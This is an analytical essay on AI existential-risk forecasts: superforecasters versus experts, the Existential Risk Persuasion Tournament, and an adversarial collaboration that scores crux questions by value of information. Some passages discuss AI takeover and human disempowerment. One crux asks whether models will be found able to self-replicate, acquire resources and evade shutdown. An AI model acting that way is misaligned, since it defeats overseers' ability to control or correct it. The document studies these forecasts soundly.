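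Forecasters' answers about AGI depend heavily on its definition. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. When a later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. Forecast dates have also moved earlier. The Good Judgment forecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which implies a median date of around 2060 if it arrives this century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median on the same condition is 2047, although the panel and the definition are different. Earlier arrival would not by itself raise the 1% estimate much. Increasing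 the probability of the timelines premise from 80% to 100% raises the product of the medians by only a quarter, unless the extra years before 2070 also make the later premises more likely.

The forecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying this by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, more than twice their overall answer to Carlsmith's question and about twelve times the product of his premises. The later deadline could explain the difference. If AGI arrives in the 2060s, most of the danger might well come after 2070, which Carlsmith's question doesn't cover. But asking one direct question instead of breaking it into six steps may also have raised the estimate. Separating the two effects would require the same people to answer the direct question with a 2070 deadline.

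### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith wrote that he had updated somewhat towards the superforecasters, though not heavily, and gave no new estimate. The arguments in their reviews had not moved him much. He was also unsure how far to defer to forecasts given without arguments on long-range questions, where superforecasters' record is less proven. He had already taken into account that many other thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did.

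That last reason is valid but limited. Carlsmith accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less worried. How much less depends on how surprising they were. For example, someone who puts the risk at 10% might think there is an 80% chance that a panel's estimate will be lower, and would rise to 14% if it isn't. To be consistent, they should fall only to 9% if it is, since 80% of 9 plus 20% of 14 is 10. Carlsmith thought he would have expected lower numbers, but he hadn't written down a forecast beforehand, and expecting lower numbers doesn't mean expecting numbers this low. By the time he replied, his own estimate was above 10%, more than ten times the superforecasters' 1%.

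Carlsmith's point about the written arguments is weaker, for a reason he raised himself. He suspected that much of the dispute is about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations people have noticed. Weights are harder to argue about, and good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging them. If so, the reviews would contain little that was new to him even if the superforecasters were right, so his finding the reviews unpersuasive is only slight evidence that the superforecasters are wrong.

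The doubt about long-range forecasts is a better reason for caution, but it applies to Carlsmith too. Nobody has tested his judgment over fifty years either, and he had spent much of his time among people already worried about AI. The superforecasters' unproven record is a reason to give them less weight, but not to give Carlsmith more. Even modest deference to them would have lowered his estimate a lot. If he had started at 10% and given their 1% a quarter of the weight in log-odds, he would have ended at about 6%, or about 3% with equal weights.

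He was also reluctant to defer on the last premise, which he saw as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. Someone might expect people to live well under AI systems they no longer controlled, or think that a civilisation of such systems could be valuable in itself, and a forecasting record is little evidence of whether they are right. This is a fair reason to ignore the superforecasters' 40% for this premise, but the disagreement remains without it. Their medians for the first five premises give about a 0.5% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070, roughly a tenth of the 5.4% in Carlsmith's report.

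Carlsmith's reasons support a moderate revision better than a very small one, and "somewhat" could mean either. He did say that he had become more sceptical of his own reasoning because of the result, the persuasion tournament, and the fact that neither financial markets nor academic economists seemed to expect explosive economic growth from AI with as high a probability as he did.

Another group of forecasters complicates the case for deference. Samotsvety (2022), a team whose members mostly had very strong records on public forecasting platforms, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Almost everyone gave at least 5% to disempowerment by 2070, and many gave 10% or more, though one of the team's founders had expected a great deal of scepticism. In September 2022, the same month the superforecasters wrote their reviews, eleven members estimated the chance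 of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070. Their combined estimate was 38%, compared with the 6% that Good Judgment's forecasters later gave on a similar question.

The questions differed because Samotsvety's had no deadline and covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Samotsvety had also recruited some members through social connections, which tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. But the estimate from the five members who had not been highly engaged in that movement before joining was still 23%, nearly four times the superforecasters' figure. Individual answers in the whole group ranged from 4% to 98%.

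A reader who wants to defer to good forecasters therefore has to choose which ones. The founder who published Samotsvety's numbers ranked its aggregate above one from superforecasters, though he admitted he was biased. He ranked both below the views of individuals with great judgment who had spent a very long time on the question, and gave Carlsmith as one of two examples.

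## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Carlsmith's invited reviewers and Good Judgment's superforecasters assessed the same report, but the two groups never argued with each other. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and experts together to argue in a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It put 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate change and existential risk in general into teams, and paid them to forecast and argue well. The organisers expected the groups' estimates to converge, but *Forecasting existential risks* (2023) reported "large-scale disagreement and minimal convergence of beliefs".

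Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger had applied for the funding in the summer of 2021. Many people were then quoting the estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, although these were Ord's own guesses about several fields. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group's views. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, some three pages long, so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event.

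### Stages and payments

In the first stage, participants forecast alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for more discussion and another revision. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, and the explanations and discussions came to more than five million words.

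All participants had to answer the main questions about extinction and catastrophe, most of them for several dates up to 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the forecasts, gives a total of 59 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives 172, presumably because it counts each date and variant separately.

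Organisers can easily pay for accuracy when a question resolves soon. The tournament's organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and calculated them with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. A common rule of this kind gives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, where *p* is the forecast. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for answering 70%, 0.25 for answering 50% and 0.30 for answering 100%. When the near-term questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

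Few people would try harder today for a reward in 2100, so for the long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, a method they had proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, in which forecasters predict one another's judgments. Participants gave their own probability without any reward, then could earn money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would answer. In a separate experiment, Karger and his colleagues had tried the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved soon enough to check. The 500 people who predicted superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as the 500 who earned money for being right, and both groups did better than the 500 who had no incentive. However, the method is only as good as the people whose answers participants predict, and superforecasters' accuracy on such long-range questions is unproven.

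The tournament offered separate cash prizes for persuasion, and teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations. But no payment rewarded anyone for changing their own mind about human extinction. A superforecaster could understand the experts' case, correctly predict their answer and collect the bonus without changing their own estimate.

### How far the medians moved

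The plainest sign of movement was on extinction caused by AI by 2100. The expert figures here are medians for the AI experts only.

| | First stage | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.12 points (−0.28 in log-odds) |
| AI experts' median | 6% | 3% | −3 points (−0.72 in log-odds) |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | Down 52% |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 | Down 34% |
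| Gap in log-odds | 2.54 | 2.09 | Down 18% |

The medians moved closer together on all three measures, but how much depends on the measure. The gap halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds. Karger, rounding, told Rodriguez and Harris that the difference was about tenfold both before and afterwards, and that anyone who cares about ratios should see little convergence.

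All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters' median also fell. If each group had given equal weight, in log-odds, to its own first median and the other group's, both would have finished at about 1.8%. The experts moved a little more than halfway from 6% to that figure, while the superforecasters moved away from it. The experts' case therefore seems not to have made the superforecasters more worried on balance.

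It is harder to tell whether the superforecasters' arguments reassured the experts. Karger noted that the experts might have responded to news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time, and there was no comparison group to rule this out. Some of the fall between the first and last stages could also have happened during the second stage, when experts were talking only to other experts.

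The narrowing is statistically significant (*p* < 0.05) only if each person's forecast counts as independent, and Karger warned against putting much weight on it for that reason. The forecasters had spent months reading each other's comments, so their forecasts were not independent. If, for example, 48 forecasters worked in four teams of twelve and the correlation between teammates' answers was 0.2, a standard correction would divide the sample by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2, or 3.2, leaving the equivalent of only 15 independent people.

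Dropout makes the comparison even more doubtful. If the dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts apply to everyone who started, about 65 superforecasters and 44 experts were left at the end, and only some of those 44 worked on AI. Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring changes of belief, though not for the final numbers. He thought those who left would not have updated much anyway, and said those who stayed had barely changed their minds. But if that was also true of the AI experts who stayed, much of the halving of their median must be due to who left.

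*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports how the spread of answers within each group, measured by standard deviation, changed on two questions about when advanced AI will arrive. Among superforecasters, it fell by 38% on one question and 42% on the other. Among experts, it rose by 35% and 207%, roughly tripling on the second question. A few very distant dates can inflate a standard deviation, especially in a shrinking group, so these increases may not mean that many experts moved apart. The superforecasters came to agree more with each other about dates, but they remained far from the experts on extinction.

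### AI compared with nuclear war and pandemics

In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers wrote that, measured in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The choice of measure matters a great deal for extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
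| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 | 1.84 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 | 2.09 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7.4 | 2.01 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 | 0.93 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 | 1.84 |

The gap on extinction from AI is more than five times the gap on extinction from nuclear war in percentage points, but almost the same size in log-odds. The AI gap matters more for spending decisions, but it does not reflect a deeper difference of outlook than the gap on nuclear war.

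The groups agreed much more closely about events with a historical record. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed to the questions on natural pandemics, where the experts' estimate of 8% was only twice the superforecasters' 4%. Both groups also gave similar answers about how much the climate would warm and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. He thought they disagreed sharply only about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover. His explanation fits the figures better than the idea that something about AI in particular makes people stubborn.

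People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Karger suspects that this reflects an underlying belief about how fragile the world is, although he grants that AI could also raise the other risks directly. If that belief is the reason, an argument about AI systems alone would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

The gap was also not mainly about when AGI will arrive. Most participants in both groups expected AGI by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' 3%, which did not assume AGI by 2070.

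### Whether anyone argued

The tournament tested persuasion only if people tried to persuade each other, and several participants doubt that they did. One wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that they put a lot of thought into their first forecasts but lost interest in the first discussion round, when nobody on their team, themselves included, started a discussion, and soon asked to withdraw. Another commenter, whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster, wrote that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, and that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world.

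Some participants who wanted to debate found the tournament slow. In comments under the institute's announcement, they described teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, who left hastily written notes. Feedback took more than a week to arrive, and by then the person who had asked for it had forgotten the details. One participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Another kept wanting to set up calls and could not remember ever changing their own mind, or anyone else's, in a comment thread.

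These recollections come from a few people who chose to write about the experience, and disappointed participants may be more likely to do so. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, gives a more mixed account. He told Rodriguez and Harris that some conversations were very good, while others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He could not say how common each kind was. In some exchanges, an expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and neither would get any further. In more productive ones, someone would point out a fact that another person had missed, and that person would update. This difference matters for argument synthesis because a report can easily supply a missing fact but can't make readers trust the people who wrote it.

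Karger also argued that critics can say of any study that people should have thought for longer, and that his participants had engaged more deeply than those in earlier studies of these risks. The organisers add that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. This is their best reply, since it suggests that silent teams do not explain the whole result. But an active participant may have written dozens of comments on nuclear treaties and vaccines and very few on AI.

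Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most of the others, thought this had happened. In a passage Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, he complains that the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Karger mentioned that such a project would take 50 hours, which leaves a little more than three hours for each of 15 questions, including reading, forecasting, writing and debate. Reading Carlsmith's report alone could easily take longer. Karger now agrees that he should have asked fewer questions.

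McCluskey remembers one clear success in persuading a teammate, who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematical theory of causality, and the teammate came to think that the problem might be solvable. However, he probably had several similar doubts that he never got round to describing. Persuasion may often have worked like this, by removing one objection at a time, and the tournament ended long before anyone had addressed them all.

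Some forecasts changed without any persuasion. A biology expert wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that he or she had gone along with everyone else's predictions on AI, having little to contribute. The same expert put the risk of biological catastrophe higher than the superforecasters did and failed to convince them, partly because the tournament had a policy against sharing hazardous information. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, less than a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. The experts could not make a fuller case on this subject under the tournament's rules, though one might not have changed the superforecasters' minds.

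### Whether the arguments were new to them

Alexander suggested that the estimates were also low because many participants had not really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little for even a clever person to absorb them. He added that the "AI experts" might include people who build robot arms. McCluskey likewise noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he saw only a small part of the tournament.

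Some evidence from outside the tournament supports this. Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew the least about them were also the least worried. However, people who think a danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it, so low concern could have caused the unfamiliarity. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also objected that the arguments are not hard to understand, and that the participants understood them well enough but didn't find them plausible.

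The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report are better evidence on whether unfamiliarity with the arguments kept the tournament's estimates low. They had read the whole argument, and their first median for existential catastrophe by 2070 was 0.3%. The tournament's superforecasters, many of whom had perhaps read very little on the subject, put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the outcomes, dates and people were different. Still, if unfamiliarity had been the main reason for the low estimates, we would expect the report's reviewers to have been noticeably more worried.

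New arguments should also change people's minds the most. If the superforecasters had never heard the case for concern, the tournament was a good opportunity to persuade them, but their median forecast fell. Either they never heard the case in a convincing form, or they heard it and were not convinced. Participants' accounts suggest some of both, and each side thought the other was poorly informed. One sceptic of AI risk wrote that most of the concerned people he met had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticisms of their view.

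About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures that a reader quoted from the organisers' report in a comment on the announcement. Many of the experts had therefore probably known the arguments for years and already settled on an estimate. Some of the original gap between the groups may reflect their different social circles rather than expertise. Recruiting experts differently might have produced a smaller initial gap and experts less attached to their answers.

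Karger accepts that his experts were a convenience sample of people who were available and willing. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Both groups may have been skewed by who chose not to take part. The most alarmed experts may have thought they had more urgent things to do, and at least three superforecasters declined because they considered the risks negligible and expected to be bored. If many people stayed away for such reasons, the tournament brought together the more moderate members of each camp, who still did not converge.

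### Numbers that depend on the wording

The public's estimates raise a different doubt, about whether stated probabilities measure belief well enough to show a change in it. Several hundred people recruited online first gave medians of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The organisers then asked again, this time for odds, and supplied eight or ten examples of events with known low probabilities, such as death by lightning. The medians dropped to one in 30 million and one in 15 million. Either the switch to odds or the examples could have caused the fall.

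For AI, this is a fall of about 13 units of log-odds, roughly eighteen times the AI experts' change over four months of discussion. The examples probably pulled some answers down. When the organisers removed the lowest examples from the list in a later survey, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express it.

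Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody had yet tried this on superforecasters or experts. A large effect would cast doubt on the absolute level of their estimates, and so on whether superforecasters think extinction is as likely as 0.38% or experts think it is as likely as 3%. It would cast less doubt on the finding about persuasion, because participants answered in the same format throughout. Still, someone who chose a number just to mean "very unlikely" could become considerably more worried without changing it. Small changes of mind may therefore have gone unrecorded, especially among superforecasters whose answers were already far below 1%.

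### What the organisers concluded

Two outside evaluators also reviewed the organisers' report for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The Unjournal published their reviews as *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). After a shorter version of the report appeared in a journal, the Unjournal asked an AI model to compare the versions and check whether the organisers had followed the evaluators' advice. It reported the result in a comment: some changes seemed to reflect the evaluations, but several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference, had not led to changes. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or the model might be wrong. More statistical inference would be useful here because the evidence for convergence depends heavily on treating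 teammates as independent.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute the stalemate partly to psychology. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when embarrassing feedback on their accuracy was a remote prospect. Karger has also blamed the tournament's design. The organisers never put the two sides on a call together, set minimum hours for discussion or sent anyone in to find out why two people could not resolve a disagreement. He concluded that changing strongly held beliefs is harder than he had thought, and that the tournament's structure may have been poorly suited to doing so.

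The case against argument synthesis is therefore narrower than the headline result suggests. A report is much like what the participants received, which was written reasoning from strangers on one of many subjects they had to divide their time among. The tournament is fairly good evidence that such material leaves most of the gap between superforecasters and experts in place, even when there are prizes for writing it well. But hardly anyone in the tournament studied one question for weeks and had to deal with other participants' objections, so the result is poor evidence about people who do.

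In a post about the organisers' next steps, Avital Morris and the institute wrote that participants had "disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament" as at the beginning, and that they wanted to check that this was not a fluke of the method. They proposed that each side explain the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction before answering them, and that both sides agree in advance on which near-term events would change their estimates. The most and least worried participants had made similar forecasts on many of the tournament's short-range questions, so those outcomes could not show which group was right about 2100. The institute had completed some of this work by the time of the post, including a discussion devoted entirely to AI.

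## An eight-week discussion between concerned and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its AI discussion in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on methods and look for what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people with high estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and 11 with low ones. They asked both groups to look for cruxes, which here meant questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100.

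The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had given extinction from AI a probability below 1% in the tournament, where they had also stood out for their good explanations and cooperative manner. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to give existential catastrophe a probability above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the people they chose also had strong public forecasting records.

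The organisers asked the sceptics to begin by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this might be the most important century in history, and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Participants then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Participants could be paid for three to ten hours of work a week, and some did more without pay. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

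### How far the medians moved

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% | −5 points (−0.29 in log-odds) |
| Sceptical group's median | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.02 points (+0.18 in log-odds) |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | Down 20% |
| Ratio | 250 | 167 | Down 33% |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | Down 8% |

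The gap shrank on all three measures, but the discussion probably caused little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them credited public and policy attention to AI, and their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20%, and from 21% to 18%, though the first gave this as only part of the reason. These three changes account for about 3.5 of the 4.6 percentage points by which the group's mean fell. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could well have come from the discussion. A fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and the sixth gave no reason.

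The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much 22 similar people would have changed their forecasts in those two months without the discussion. Regression to the mean would also have lowered the concerned group's forecasts and raised the sceptics', as happened here.

The selection could also have had the opposite effect, by producing two groups who were unusually hard to persuade. The sceptics had already taken part in one long exercise on these risks and were still sceptical enough to qualify for this one. The organisers picked the concerned participants partly for their ability to present their side clearly, and people with that skill have usually held their views for some time. Someone who had never thought much about the subject might respond quite differently to the same eight weeks of discussion.

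Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. At least some of those scholars had results from new joint studies to consider, whereas the participants in 2023 had mainly each other's arguments and forecasts.

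### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the longer term, and differences of worldview that go beyond AI.

Critics of the tournament had favoured poor engagement as the explanation for the disagreement. To test this, the organisers ended the project with a survey asking participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave very similar lists. Both said that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. Both also said that the concerned group sees alignment as an unsolved problem and expects competition to make developers careless. One sceptic, called Blake in the published account,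 even wrote in the concerned group's voice, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

One noticeable difference between the lists was that sceptics were much more likely to include, among the best arguments for concern, the precautionary argument that a danger this large deserves great care even if it is unlikely. People who put the risk at 25% have less need of that argument. Many sceptics took it seriously and considered even their own low forecasts worryingly high.

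Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persisted because participants engaged poorly with each other. The evidence is stronger for the sceptics, whose median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points although they did extra reading, questioned experts and worked a median of 80 hours. The concerned group spent less than half as long on the project, so the evidence is weaker for them. The organisers also relied on their own judgement of how similar the lists were, and did not ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. Some people in both groups complained that the other side had not. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied.

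Someone can also summarise an argument accurately without having thought through what would follow if it were true. The organisers accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. Still, the simpler complaint, that sceptics are sceptical because nobody has explained the case to them properly, does not fit these 11 people.

### Measuring what an answer would be worth

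If the groups mainly disagreed about the next few years, learning what had happened by 2030 should bring them much closer together. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers might narrow the disagreement in this way. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and developed four that participants spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what their probability of existential catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". The organisers used those estimates to calculate the probability of catastrophe after a "no".

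They then scored each question by its value of information (VOI), which measures how far learning the answer is expected to reduce one person's uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is zero at a probability of 0% or 100% and highest at 50%:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

If *p* is someone's probability of catastrophe and *c* their probability that the crux resolves "yes", then

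VOI = *H*(*p*) − [ *c* × *H*(*p* if yes) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*p* if no) ]

The institute's own values use base-10 logarithms, which changes the units but none of the percentages below.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts catastrophe at 25% and has a 20% chance of seeing a "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%, which average to 25% when weighted by their probabilities. The person's entropy is 0.562 now, and would be 0.232 after a "yes" and 0.608 after a "no". Their expected entropy after the answer is therefore 0.533, so the VOI is 0.029. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.562, so this question is expected to remove about 5% as much uncertainty as a perfect answer would.

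That figure is not higher because the answer will be "no" four times out of five, even though a "yes" could cut someone's estimate to a quarter of its starting value. A "no" raises the estimate only from 25% to 29.7%, which leaves the person slightly less certain than before because the new estimate is closer to 50%.

The example is typical of the best question that the project found for each concerned participant. The median VOI of participants' own most informative questions was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% in the sceptical group. A question can also have a VOI of zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the page with the project's data and code, gives the example of a cyberattack question for someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not a cyberattack hurts a hundred people.

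Sceptics with low estimates can still change their minds dramatically, but they have to regard the events that would make them do so as unlikely. Someone at 0.1%, for example, cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because that event alone would contribute more than 0.1% to their overall probability.

### What would change each group's mind

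The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. Each number is a separate median and may come from a different person, so the figures in a row need not be consistent with each other.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptical: chance of "yes" | Sceptical: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate by itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
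| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimates have halved | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Most experts on a panel chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
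| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group these people were alignment researchers, and for the sceptics they were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of view by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply planning to copy them. The questions are therefore less useful than their scores suggest, because they don't identify that evidence.

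Apart from that, the groups' top questions hardly overlapped. The concerned group cared about progress on alignment and whether AI would show dangerous abilities. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop a technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI systems would actually seek power or interfere with an election. Several topics that come up often in public debate had no value for the median member of either group, including faster US growth, compulsory testing of AI systems, and a partisan divide over AI. In some cases this was probably because of the wording. Many participants thought 4% growth would not be very unusual by past standards, so they would learn little about AI from it.

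The groups disagreed widely about the near future. For example, the concerned group thought it 80% likely that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, while the sceptics thought it 10% likely. But these differences explain little of the main disagreement. If the median sceptic adopted the concerned group's 25% for the evaluators' finding, but still put the chance of catastrophe at 1% with that finding and 0.10% without it, their overall estimate would rise to about 0.33%. This is more than triple the original figure but still about one-sixtieth of the concerned group's final 20%.

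### Questions that narrow the gap and questions that widen it

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer. The institute's value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far an answer is expected to narrow the gap between them. It starts from a measure of disagreement that combines two of the gaps used earlier:

*D* = (gap in probability) × (gap in log-odds)

*D* also has an interpretation in terms of forecasting scores. If each person could be right, it adds what the other would gain on average by switching to their view. VOD is the expected fall in *D*:

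VOD = *D* now − [ *c* × *D* if yes + (1 − *c*) × *D* if no ]

The two people may disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the organisers set *c* by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The pair should end up closer together if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

The evaluators' finding was the best narrowing crux. It asks whether ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The organisers scored it for all 121 possible pairs of one concerned and one sceptical participant, and it was the best narrowing question for 49 of them. In the median pair, which consists of Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, it has the following effects:

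| | Now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| *D* | 1.13 | 1.60 | 0.92 |

Yael puts the chance of a "yes" at 31.5% and Blake at 15%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 22%. Weighting the last two columns by this probability gives an expected *D* of about 1.07, a fall of about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the original 22.7 points and report an expected gap of 21.5 points. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives about 21.7. By either method, the best question in the project would be expected to narrow the gap by roughly one point.

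If evaluators did find these abilities, Yael and Blake would be further apart than they are now. They would move closer only if evaluators did not find them, mainly because Yael would become less worried. Yael does not expect the gap to narrow on average, because a consistent forecaster's expected future estimate equals their present one. Using Yael's own 31.5% probability that evaluators will find the abilities, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. All of the expected narrowing comes from giving weight to Blake's lower probability, since Yael's may be too high.

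A "yes" would barely change Blake's estimate, but Blake isn't typical of the sceptics. Their median would rise tenfold, to 1%, while the concerned group's would stay at about 25%. The gap between the groups would fall from 5.8 to 3.5 in log-odds, a far larger change than eight weeks of discussion produced. This possibility adds little to the VOD because the median sceptic thinks a "yes" is only 1% likely. A question can therefore have a low VOD even if a "yes" would bring the groups much closer together.

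Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. A sceptic called James noted that the abilities might only just meet the criteria, that the question doesn't require an AI to harm anyone, and that such a finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants would even find a "yes" reassuring, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong added that the criteria differ greatly in difficulty. One describes a task that would take a team of human engineers if the model runs on specialised hardware, so people who accept the same test result could still disagree about whether it counts.

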